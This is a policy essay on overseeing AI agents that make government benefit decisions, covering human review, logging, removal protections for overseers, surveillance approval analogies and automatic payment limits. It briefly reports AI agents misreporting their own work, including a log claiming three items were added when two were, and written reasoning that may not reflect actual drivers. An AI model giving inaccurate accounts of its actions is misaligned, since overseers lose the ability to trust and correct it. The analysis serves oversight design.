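Newer work suggests agents make this harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that browses the web and shows its steps. In the first study, the participants all worked for a large technology company and knew about agents. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In 10 of 12 attempts, the person and the agent together got it wrong.

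The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. But the finding about confidence is worrying for an agency, because a tribunal can take a reviewer's signature as evidence that someone checked the agent's work.

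In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears people out. When agents keep asking for approval, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also argues that people who rarely do a task lose the skill to judge it. This is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from software developers and older kinds of automation, so the size of these effects among caseworkers is unknown. The danger is still plausible, because a benefits office that hires staff only to supervise an agent will eventually have few people who have ever decided a claim.

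A reasonable reply to Green is that reviewers don't simply approve whatever an algorithm recommends. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations about 70% of the time, and several studies in which people frequently overrode the algorithm. One study found a subset of judges who outperformed the algorithm. But overrides help only if they improve decisions, and the review also cites evidence that racial bias may explain some of them.

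Human review also works in ordinary offices. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a British interviewee described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it described "something completely different". Without that check, the client might have received the wrong care plan. The story is second-hand but fits the other evidence. The social worker knew the case, had one document to read and saw it before anybody acted. An agent that updated the care plan directly would have removed all three advantages unless the agency had set it to wait for review.

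Better working conditions could make reviewers more effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, train on cases known to be wrong, see the system's limits when they make a decision, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. An agency could also secretly mix known errors into reviewers' daily files, without letting the false decisions take effect. The share of these errors that reviewers caught would be the missing number in the sampling formula. An agency that has never measured this share can't tell how much protection its human review provides.

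Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, including with evidence that the proposed human review works, and then to get democratic approval. This would probably stop some bad systems. But this approval, too, is triggered by an event, the proposal to adopt the algorithm, and the agent may change after the vote.

### What a log must hold

When real-time review fails, an overseer has to reconstruct what happened. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, governing an agent depends on who authorised an act, what record makes it reviewable, who may question it and what repair is still possible. For the stopped benefit, the log should identify the model version, the agent's instructions and what each database returned at the time, because the claimant's earnings record may have changed since. It should also include every action, every approval request and its answer,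 the notice to the claimant, and the steps needed to restore the payment.

Overseers can't rely only on an agent's own account of its work. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to an online food order. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A more reliable log would come from the databases and payment systems that the agent uses, which can record what it did. The written reasoning is still worth keeping as a clue to why the agent acted.

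Somebody then has to keep the log, but US federal rules may not require the agency to preserve it. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using AI does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt, an output or an audit trail may become one if the agency relies on it in a decision, uses it for official business, shares it or brings it into the agency's systems. A query that an employee never acts on probably isn't a record.

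Three parts of the guidance could weaken oversight of agents:

- Material that sits with an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is "not necessarily" something the agency has received, unless the agency captures it and uses it. An agency could leave an agent's only detailed log with the vendor.
- Keeping an audit trail inside an AI system doesn't make it a record. Capturing it for an investigation does. If an agency treated agents' logs this way, the log might become a record only after somebody suspected a fault, and by then it might no longer exist.
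- An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the later record that the first one helped to produce. An agent's working steps could therefore disappear once the decision letter exists.

When an AI system stops someone's benefit, a lawyer could argue convincingly that its log is a federal record. The agency relied on the log, and federal law requires agencies to document their decisions well enough for Congress to scrutinise them and to protect the people affected. But the National Archives leaves each agency mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record. Its list of common AI uses covers research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions, but not agents that act on cases. The Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

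Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The National Archives has a practical reason not to treat every prompt as a record. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May, and many of their prompts are no more important than routine notes. The log matters more when an agent stops someone's income, and a separate rule for agents could require agencies to keep it for at least as long as the person can appeal or sue.

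North Carolina has stricter rules for state and local records. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, the state's retention requirements cover prompts and AI outputs, and officials generally can't destroy public records except under an approved schedule. Officials can still withhold records that the law makes confidential, so keeping a claimant's log doesn't necessarily require them to publish it.

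### When several bodies share one agent

A single AI agent may use one agency's tax data, another's address register and a third's payment system, while a private company's model chooses the steps. Each body controls only part of the result and could pass its own audit even as errors add up across the steps. Suppose five bodies each contribute one step, each step is right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake spoils the decision. About 0.5% of final decisions would be wrong, or about 50 a day if the system makes 10,000.

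Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols for connecting agents can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody had the legal authority to grant that permission. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are promoting their own system of registered agents and machine-readable legal rules, but the distinction is sound. A valid password would have let the jobseeker software cancel a payment, and the cancellation would still have been unlawful.

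The Singapore Consensus gives responsibility for maintaining oversight to whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that directs the other agents. That body is best placed to see the whole chain. In government, however, it might be a contractor with no duty to give claimants reasons, or a digital ministry with no knowledge of benefits law. Estonia would face this question if Bürokratt directed other agencies' agents, as planned. It would be safer to make the agency named on the decision answer to the citizen for all of it, and leave that agency to pursue the other bodies. Otherwise a claimant could spend months finding out which of five bodies made the mistake.

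### The case for agents, and for overseers who use AI

Agents also have advantages over officials. If 500 officials made the same 10,000 decisions with a 2% error rate, they would make 200 mistakes a day, four times as many as the agent. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges, and that they are often easier to explain and correct than people. An agency that finds a fault in an agent can fix it for every later case, while retraining 500 officials takes longer and may not work.

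An agency can also test an agent by running thousands of old claims through it, changing only the claimant's nationality, and running them again. It can't test an official this way, because the official would remember the files. The agency needs to repeat each test, because the agent may not give the same answer twice. When Yorke ran an unchanged set-up five times, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that testing several steps takes far more resources than testing one answer. That is a good reason to limit what an agent may do, since a benefits agent with six permitted actions is much easier to test than one with free use of a web browser.

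An autonomous system can also leave better records than officials, who rarely write down each file they opened or each idea they rejected. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) used event traces from three laboratory experiments to identify who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. The human detected 12% of one group of agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Other agents caught many of the rest, so these figures don't measure how many errors a person could have found alone. Agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

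An overseer could divide the work in a similar way. Suppose an inspector general uses an AI reviewer to read all 10,000 daily decisions, and it catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions. The inspector's staff would receive 239 files a day, of which 40 contain real errors. At 20 minutes per file, ten people could check them in a day. This would be a large gain for offices that have lost a fifth of their staff. But five out of six flags would be false alarms, and tired reviewers might start to dismiss flags. The AI reviewer would also miss ten errors a day, so the staff would still need to check a random sample of the files it had passed.

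The AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In Yorke's test, all eight set-ups, which used the same underlying model, agreed with one another and disagreed with the human coders on 191 questions, about 16% of the total. The human coders may have been wrong about some of these, but the set-ups' agreement does not prove that they were right. An overseer should therefore not rely on the model that runs the agency's agent, and should test its reviewer on cases that experienced officials have already decided.

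Caputo borrows rules from administrative law for deciding what to delegate to AI. Legislatures give expert agencies limited tasks, and courts that can't judge the technical answer still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. An overseer could apply this by letting AI search logs and recommend an investigation, while a named official decides whether to order the agency to suspend its system. The official would have to give reasons that the agency could challenge, and an alert from the overseer's AI should not be a sufficient reason.

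## Which oversight designs hold up

An official who orders an agency to suspend its AI could be fired immediately. The usual defence is legal protection against removal, but on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled out that protection for nearly any federal official who could give such an order.

### Who can dismiss the overseer

The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Congress had let the President dismiss its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld this protection. Six justices sided with the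 President and overruled the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the constitutional clause that gives "the executive Power" to one President. He reasoned that the President needs officers to act on his behalf, and can answer to voters for their work only if he can dismiss them. When officials use power badly, Roberts wrote, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He found support in a debate in the first Congress and in a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replied that writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing for penalties are all ways of executing the law.

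Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered for the three dissenters that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing such officials and that early writers disagreed about the issue. Congress had also been creating independent agencies since 1887. She predicted "chaos" for lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

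Roberts's argument works better for a regulator of companies than for a watchdog over the President's own departments. A company that the FTC treats badly will complain, and voters can blame the President. But people who lose a benefit may not know that software was involved, and the watchdog may be the only one who can tell them. If the President can dismiss the watchdog, he can keep voters from learning about problems they would blame him for.

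The ruling leaves some officials' positions unsettled. The majority repeated an older distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. It did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears bid protests, from removal. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because the country's first central banks had also been independent of the President, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains. A new AI regulator could not claim protection on that historical basis.

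The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect administrative law judges, lower-ranking officials who hear claims inside agencies, including many appeals over federal benefits. A case about two dismissed immigration judges could be an early test, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

An overseer who can order a federal agency to stop is almost certainly using executive power, so under *Slaughter* the President must be able to dismiss that person. *Bowsher v. Synar* also bars Congress from giving executive power to an official it can remove itself. Overseers who are protected from dismissal by the President can therefore probably only investigate and report. Federal judges, who have life tenure, are the main exception. Congress might still be able to protect inspectors general from dismissal because they only investigate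 and recommend, but they work inside executive departments and a court could rule either way.

### A watchdog without a quorum

Dismissals have disabled the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which could only investigate and advise. Congress created the board on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, and its five members, drawn from both parties, review whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy. In January 2025 the White House asked members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to resign, then dismissed them without stating a cause. That left one Republican member, short of the quorum the board needs to act, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

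Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling during the government's appeal. It then put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In November 2026, James was still urging the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

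LeBlanc and Felten have a better constitutional argument than Slaughter had, because their board doesn't write rules for companies or bring cases against them. But the law that created the board doesn't expressly limit the dismissal of its members, so the judges could rule against LeBlanc and Felten without deciding the constitutional question.

Having members from both parties doesn't protect a board either. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) reports that by 10 July, less than two weeks after *Slaughter*, Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission.

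The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restrain boards the President now controls by requiring a quorum or a supermajority for their decisions. This makes sense for a board that regulates companies, but for an overseer it helps the agency under review, because a President can dismiss enough members to stop the checks while the agency carries on. Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025) publicised the same warning about the privacy board. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring an agency to have the overseer's current approval to keep using a system. A President who removed the overseer's members would then eventually lose the use of the system.

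### Six designs compared

This table measures six designs against the five things an overseer needs:

| Design | Access | Skill | Power to stop | Sanction | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's auditor with a standing AI mandate | Legal right to records | Can build a permanent team | None | Publicity; budget cuts if legislators agree | Strong |
| Independent regulator | Legal right to records | Can build a permanent team | Yes | Orders, sometimes fines | Strong in the EU, weak in the US federal government |
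| Approval by a judge or commissioner | Mostly what the agency submits | More legal than technical | Yes, by refusing | Refusal or non-renewal | Strong |
| Another level of government | Only by law or agreement | Varies | Only where the law allows it | Fines, where the law allows them | Strong |
| Right for affected people to sue | Through the court, once a case begins | Hired experts | Yes, by court order | Damages, where the law allows them | Strong |
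| Automatic expiry of permission | Needs only a dated public record | Very little | Yes | Loss of permission | Nobody to dismiss, but lawmakers can repeal it |

*Slaughter* poses the least threat to GAO, the legislature's auditor, because GAO investigates and reports for Congress. If GAO had a standing mandate to audit high-impact AI, it could choose which systems to examine and check them again each year, instead of mostly waiting for a legislator to ask. It would still depend on others to act, as it did when Homeland Security refused automatic body cameras.

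Congress can still create a regulator with the power to suspend federal AI systems, but the President could dismiss its head for using that power. The regulator would keep some use, because its suspension orders would stay in force after the dismissal until a successor withdrew them. Congress could require the successor to publish the reasons for withdrawing one.

States and cities have more freedom because *Slaughter* concerns the federal Constitution's rules on the President, not governors or mayors. In November 2025, New York City's council voted unanimously to create an office of algorithmic accountability. This was at least the city's third attempt in six years to regulate its own algorithms, according to City & State New York (2025). The office would assess agencies' AI tools, set rules for buying and using them, and publish a list of those it had reviewed. It would also audit tools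 already in use and investigate complaints from the public (New York City Council, 2025).

The new office did not start work immediately after the vote. In March 2026, the city's technology office still managed the annual list of agency algorithms, as New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35* (2026) shows. The council's summary of the new office's powers lists auditing, monitoring and regulating, but not the power to order an agency to switch off a tool. The council calls the office independent, but how independent it is will depend on who appoints and who can dismiss its head.

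A government can't dismiss overseers who work for another level of government, which is why states have been able to keep up pressure on federal polluters for decades. But a state can't demand a federal agency's AI logs or fine it unless Congress consents. Congress would find it easier to oversee the states' use of AI by making safeguards a condition of the federal money that supports state benefit programmes.

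A right to sue is similarly protected and does not depend on any official's willingness to act. OMB's AI memo creates no such right, so Congress would have to write one into law. Congress could also let organisations sue, as they did over the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI. The main weakness is delay, since people can't sue over a system until they hear of it.

### What prior approval achieved in surveillance

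American surveillance has a long record of approval before use. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' calls and messages from US companies without a warrant for each target, including their communications with Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, staffed by federal judges with life tenure, approves the programme's procedures once a year. The FBI can search its share of the data for an American's name or email address if it has specific reasons to expect to find foreign intelligence.

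Yearly approval did not prevent misuse. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes a rise in improper searches from about 2016. FBI staff could run a "batch job", which searched for many people under a single justification, so one bad decision could lead to thousands of improper searches. An AI agent that applies one wrong rule to every claim creates the same risk.

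In 2018 the court held that the FBI's procedures, as staff used them, violated both the law and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The FBI then required a written reason for each search on an American. But in 2020 and 2021 reviewers found improper searches on members of Congress, on people arrested during protests, and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

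Stronger reforms followed. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI began requiring advance approval for certain sensitive searches and large batch jobs, and changed its software so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data. In 2023 it added escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. An April 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search on an American beforehand. The Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days.

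The compliance rates come from HSToday, the Justice Department's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~98% Query Compliance Rate*, Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026):

| Period | Share of searches that followed the rules | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2021–22 reforms | About 82%, if the FBI's "14% improvement" means percentage points | FBI auditors |
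| After those reforms | 96% | FBI auditors |
| 2023 | About 98% | Justice Department |
| After the April 2024 law | 98.6%, searches on Americans only | Justice Department |
| Figure published March 2026 | 98.9%, searches on Americans only | Justice Department |

The error rate for FBI searches had fallen from about 18% to 2% before the law required approval for every search, and has since fallen only to a little over 1%, though these rates cover different kinds of search. Approval of batch jobs and sensitive searches, introduced earlier, may have helped more, but it came with new software, training and penalties, so nobody can isolate its effect. The people approving searches work for the FBI, so this is evidence for having a second person inside an agency approve searches, with auditors checking afterwards, and much weaker evidence for having a judge approve each act.

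FBI searches on Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to a privacy board report summarised by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If 2% of the 2023 searches and 1.5% of the 2025 searches were improper, improper searches fell from 1,140 to 111, mostly because agents searched less. The board believes the reforms discouraged needless searches, but it worries that agents now avoid proper ones too. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general that this could lead the FBI to miss critical threats, though nobody has measured how many useful searches agents have given up.

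The figures also leave out an unknown number of searches. In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool for the same data, which the privacy board's report describes as a drop-down menu for narrowing a search. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the FBI did not count, audit or get approval for searches on Americans with this tool, so the reported compliance rate can't be taken at face value. The FBI had switched the tool off by early 2025. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that recorded searches rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in 2025. The loss of the tool may explain part of that rise.

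An approval rule for AI agents could fail in the same way. If an agent needs permission to "stop" a payment, a developer might add a function that "holds" payments without anyone asking whether the rule covers it.

Life tenure lets the court's judges write critical rulings, but it doesn't ensure that the government publishes them. The court renewed the programme's procedures on 17 March 2026 but raised concerns about filtering tools at several agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Wyden (2026) told other senators that the court had found "major compliance problems". The privacy group EPIC says in a lawsuit that the government should have released the ruling by 13 September. It was still secret in late November, while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law, according to Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72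 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026).

In Britain, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications generally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge. In an urgent case the minister can go ahead without approval, but the commissioner must decide within three working days, and a refusal ends the warrant. Removing a commissioner early generally takes a vote of both houses of Parliament.

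Commissioners rarely refuse applications. That may be because ministers prepare them carefully or because commissioners defer to ministers, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell which. But the commissioners' office also inspects how agencies use their powers, so it can compare what it approved with what the agencies did. A reviewer of AI agents would need inspections even more, because an agent can change after it is approved.

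### Permission that runs out

The surveillance court has leverage partly because its approval lasts only a year. Section 702 also expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress used the 2018 and 2024 renewals to add rules on searches. The expiry date gave legislators a reason to act, which auditors' reports often don't.

Congress could ban spending on any high-impact AI system that lacks a current, published impact assessment. OMB's memo already tells agencies to stop using systems without safeguards, but five departments gave no public account of what they had done when the deadline passed. A spending ban would have more force because, under the Antideficiency Act, officials who spend money without Congress's permission can face discipline and even prosecution. Prosecutions are almost unheard of, but the law at least puts individual officials at risk, rather than only their agency's budget.

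The funding ban should depend on a plain fact, such as the date of the last assessment. If a system lost its funding whenever GAO judged the assessment inadequate, a court might strike the law down for the reason the Supreme Court gave in *Bowsher*. But an agency could keep its funding by filing a poor assessment on time. GAO would then have to expose the poor assessment, or someone harmed by the system would have to challenge it in court.

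*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" documenting each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Under a "material-model-change trigger", an update that amounts to changing the rule the system applies would need the same process as a new rule. Courts would also practise "deference to audit", giving more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

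Caputo argues more broadly that government needs expertise to handle complex problems, but expertise makes its decisions harder for outsiders to understand. Courts and Congress have responded by demanding more records and procedures, which have themselves become hard to follow. One revision of an air-pollution standard took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, all to change a single number. Caputo reads *Slaughter* as an attempt to make government easier to understand by clarifying who is responsible. He thinks the Court is right about the problem but chose the wrong remedy, one that weakens expert agencies just when new technology calls for more expertise.

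His own distinction between knowing who is responsible and understanding the decision helps explain why *Slaughter* does little for people harmed by an AI agent. Even if they already know that the President is in charge, they still need to know that the agent matched the wrong records.

Having judges defer to audits is the riskiest of his proposals. It would give agencies a good reason to test their systems, and one audit could cover thousands of decisions, which keeps the cost down. But an agency that chose and paid a lenient auditor would gain protection in court as well as a clean report. Judges should therefore defer only to audits by someone the agency didn't choose. An audit of a whole system should also never prevent a claimant from showing that a particular decision was wrong.

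### Cost, delay and unelected vetoes

Prior approval requires many staff when it covers every decision. If an AI agent decides 10,000 claims a day and a person needs five minutes to approve each one, approval takes about 830 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time staff. If the agent stops 240 payments a day and only those stops need approval, the work takes 20 hours, or about three people. The FBI's 7,413 searches in a year come to only about 20 a day, which helps to explain how the Justice Department can audit all of them.

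Duplicate reviews also add to the cost. The Justice Department and the FBI's own audit office both reviewed every search on an American, and the inspector general thought their work should overlap less but still wanted several bodies to keep watching, because oversight had exposed the past problems. The inspector general also found the FBI's audit office persistently short of staff, with more than a dozen vacancies, so closing the Justice Department's review to save money would have been a mistake.

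Requiring new approval for every software change can also harm people, because an agency might leave a known fault in place while it waits. Under a rule modelled on Britain's urgent warrants, the agency could install an urgent repair at once, then have three working days to get approval. If it didn't get approval in that time, it would have to go back to the earlier version or to manual work. Changes that only make the agent more cautious, such as sending more cases to staff, could skip approval.

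The objection to unelected vetoes is harder to answer, because a regulator who dislikes a benefits policy could use a technical fault as an excuse to block it, and voters couldn't remove that regulator. The regulator's order should therefore be temporary, and an elected leader should be able to override it by signing a public statement of reasons. A president proud of the system might sign straight away, but voters would then know whom to blame, as Roberts wanted, and what the regulator had found.

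### A fault on a Friday evening

The designs differ most when something goes wrong outside office hours. Suppose the benefits agent above normally stops 10 payments an hour, all correctly. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the vendor installs a new version of the underlying model. When an employer changes its payroll company, the new version treats the claimant as having taken a second job, so the agent wrongly stops another 20 payments an hour, day and night.

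Claimants find out first, perhaps when a card is declined on Saturday morning, but each knows only about one payment and the agency's phone lines are closed. The vendor knows that the model has changed but not what the change has done. The times below are guesses, apart from the two automatic checks and the vendor's deadline, and they assume that each overseer acts fairly quickly:

| Who or what could halt it | How the fault comes to light | Time of halt | People wrongly cut off by then |
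|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system that accepts only assessed versions | The version number has no current assessment | Friday, 6 p.m. | 0 |
| Payment system with a limit of 360 stops in 24 hours | Stops pass the limit | Friday, midnight | 120 |
| Agency manager | Staff notice a pattern in Monday's calls | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | 1,740 |
| Regulator with power to stop | Complaints on Monday, then a look at the logs | Thursday, 9 a.m. | 2,700 |
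| Contracting officer | Vendor reports the change on the last day GSA's clause allows | Next Friday, 6 p.m. | 3,360 |
| Judge | A legal aid group finds several clients with the same problem | Second Monday, 9 a.m. | 4,620 |

An inspector general, the GAO or an ombudsman could investigate the agent but not halt it. A judge who had approved the agent months earlier would hear about the new version only if the approval was limited to the old one.

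The automatic checks hold up best because they can act before anyone understands the problem. They should be part of the payment system, where neither the vendor nor the agent can change them. They also need a person on call, because a pause doesn't return money to the 120 people who have already lost it. The agency could give that person authority to restore every payment stopped since 6 p.m. and work out on Monday which stops were correct.

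A limit that pauses automated payment cuts will sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong, for example when new tax records reveal many real changes in income. The agency would then overpay some people for a weekend and could recover most of the money. A false alarm is usually less harmful than wrongly cutting off a payment, which may leave someone unable to pay rent. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before officials cut off a recipient's payments, though it later declined to require the same for disability benefits.

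Both checks can miss faults. If the fault came from a changed field in the tax agency's data, the model's version number would stay the same, so only the limit would catch it. If the agent wrongly stopped one extra payment an hour, the daily total would rise from 240 to 264 and stay below the limit, and 8,760 people would lose money in a year.

A person would have to find that fault. One in 11 stopped payments would be wrong, so a reviewer who could recognise the error would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 32 stops. The review would take about 11 hours at 20 minutes a case. The agency could do it every week, and an auditor with a standing mandate could check that it had. If the agency found the error and did nothing, a regulator could order it to stop, or claimants could ask a judge to.
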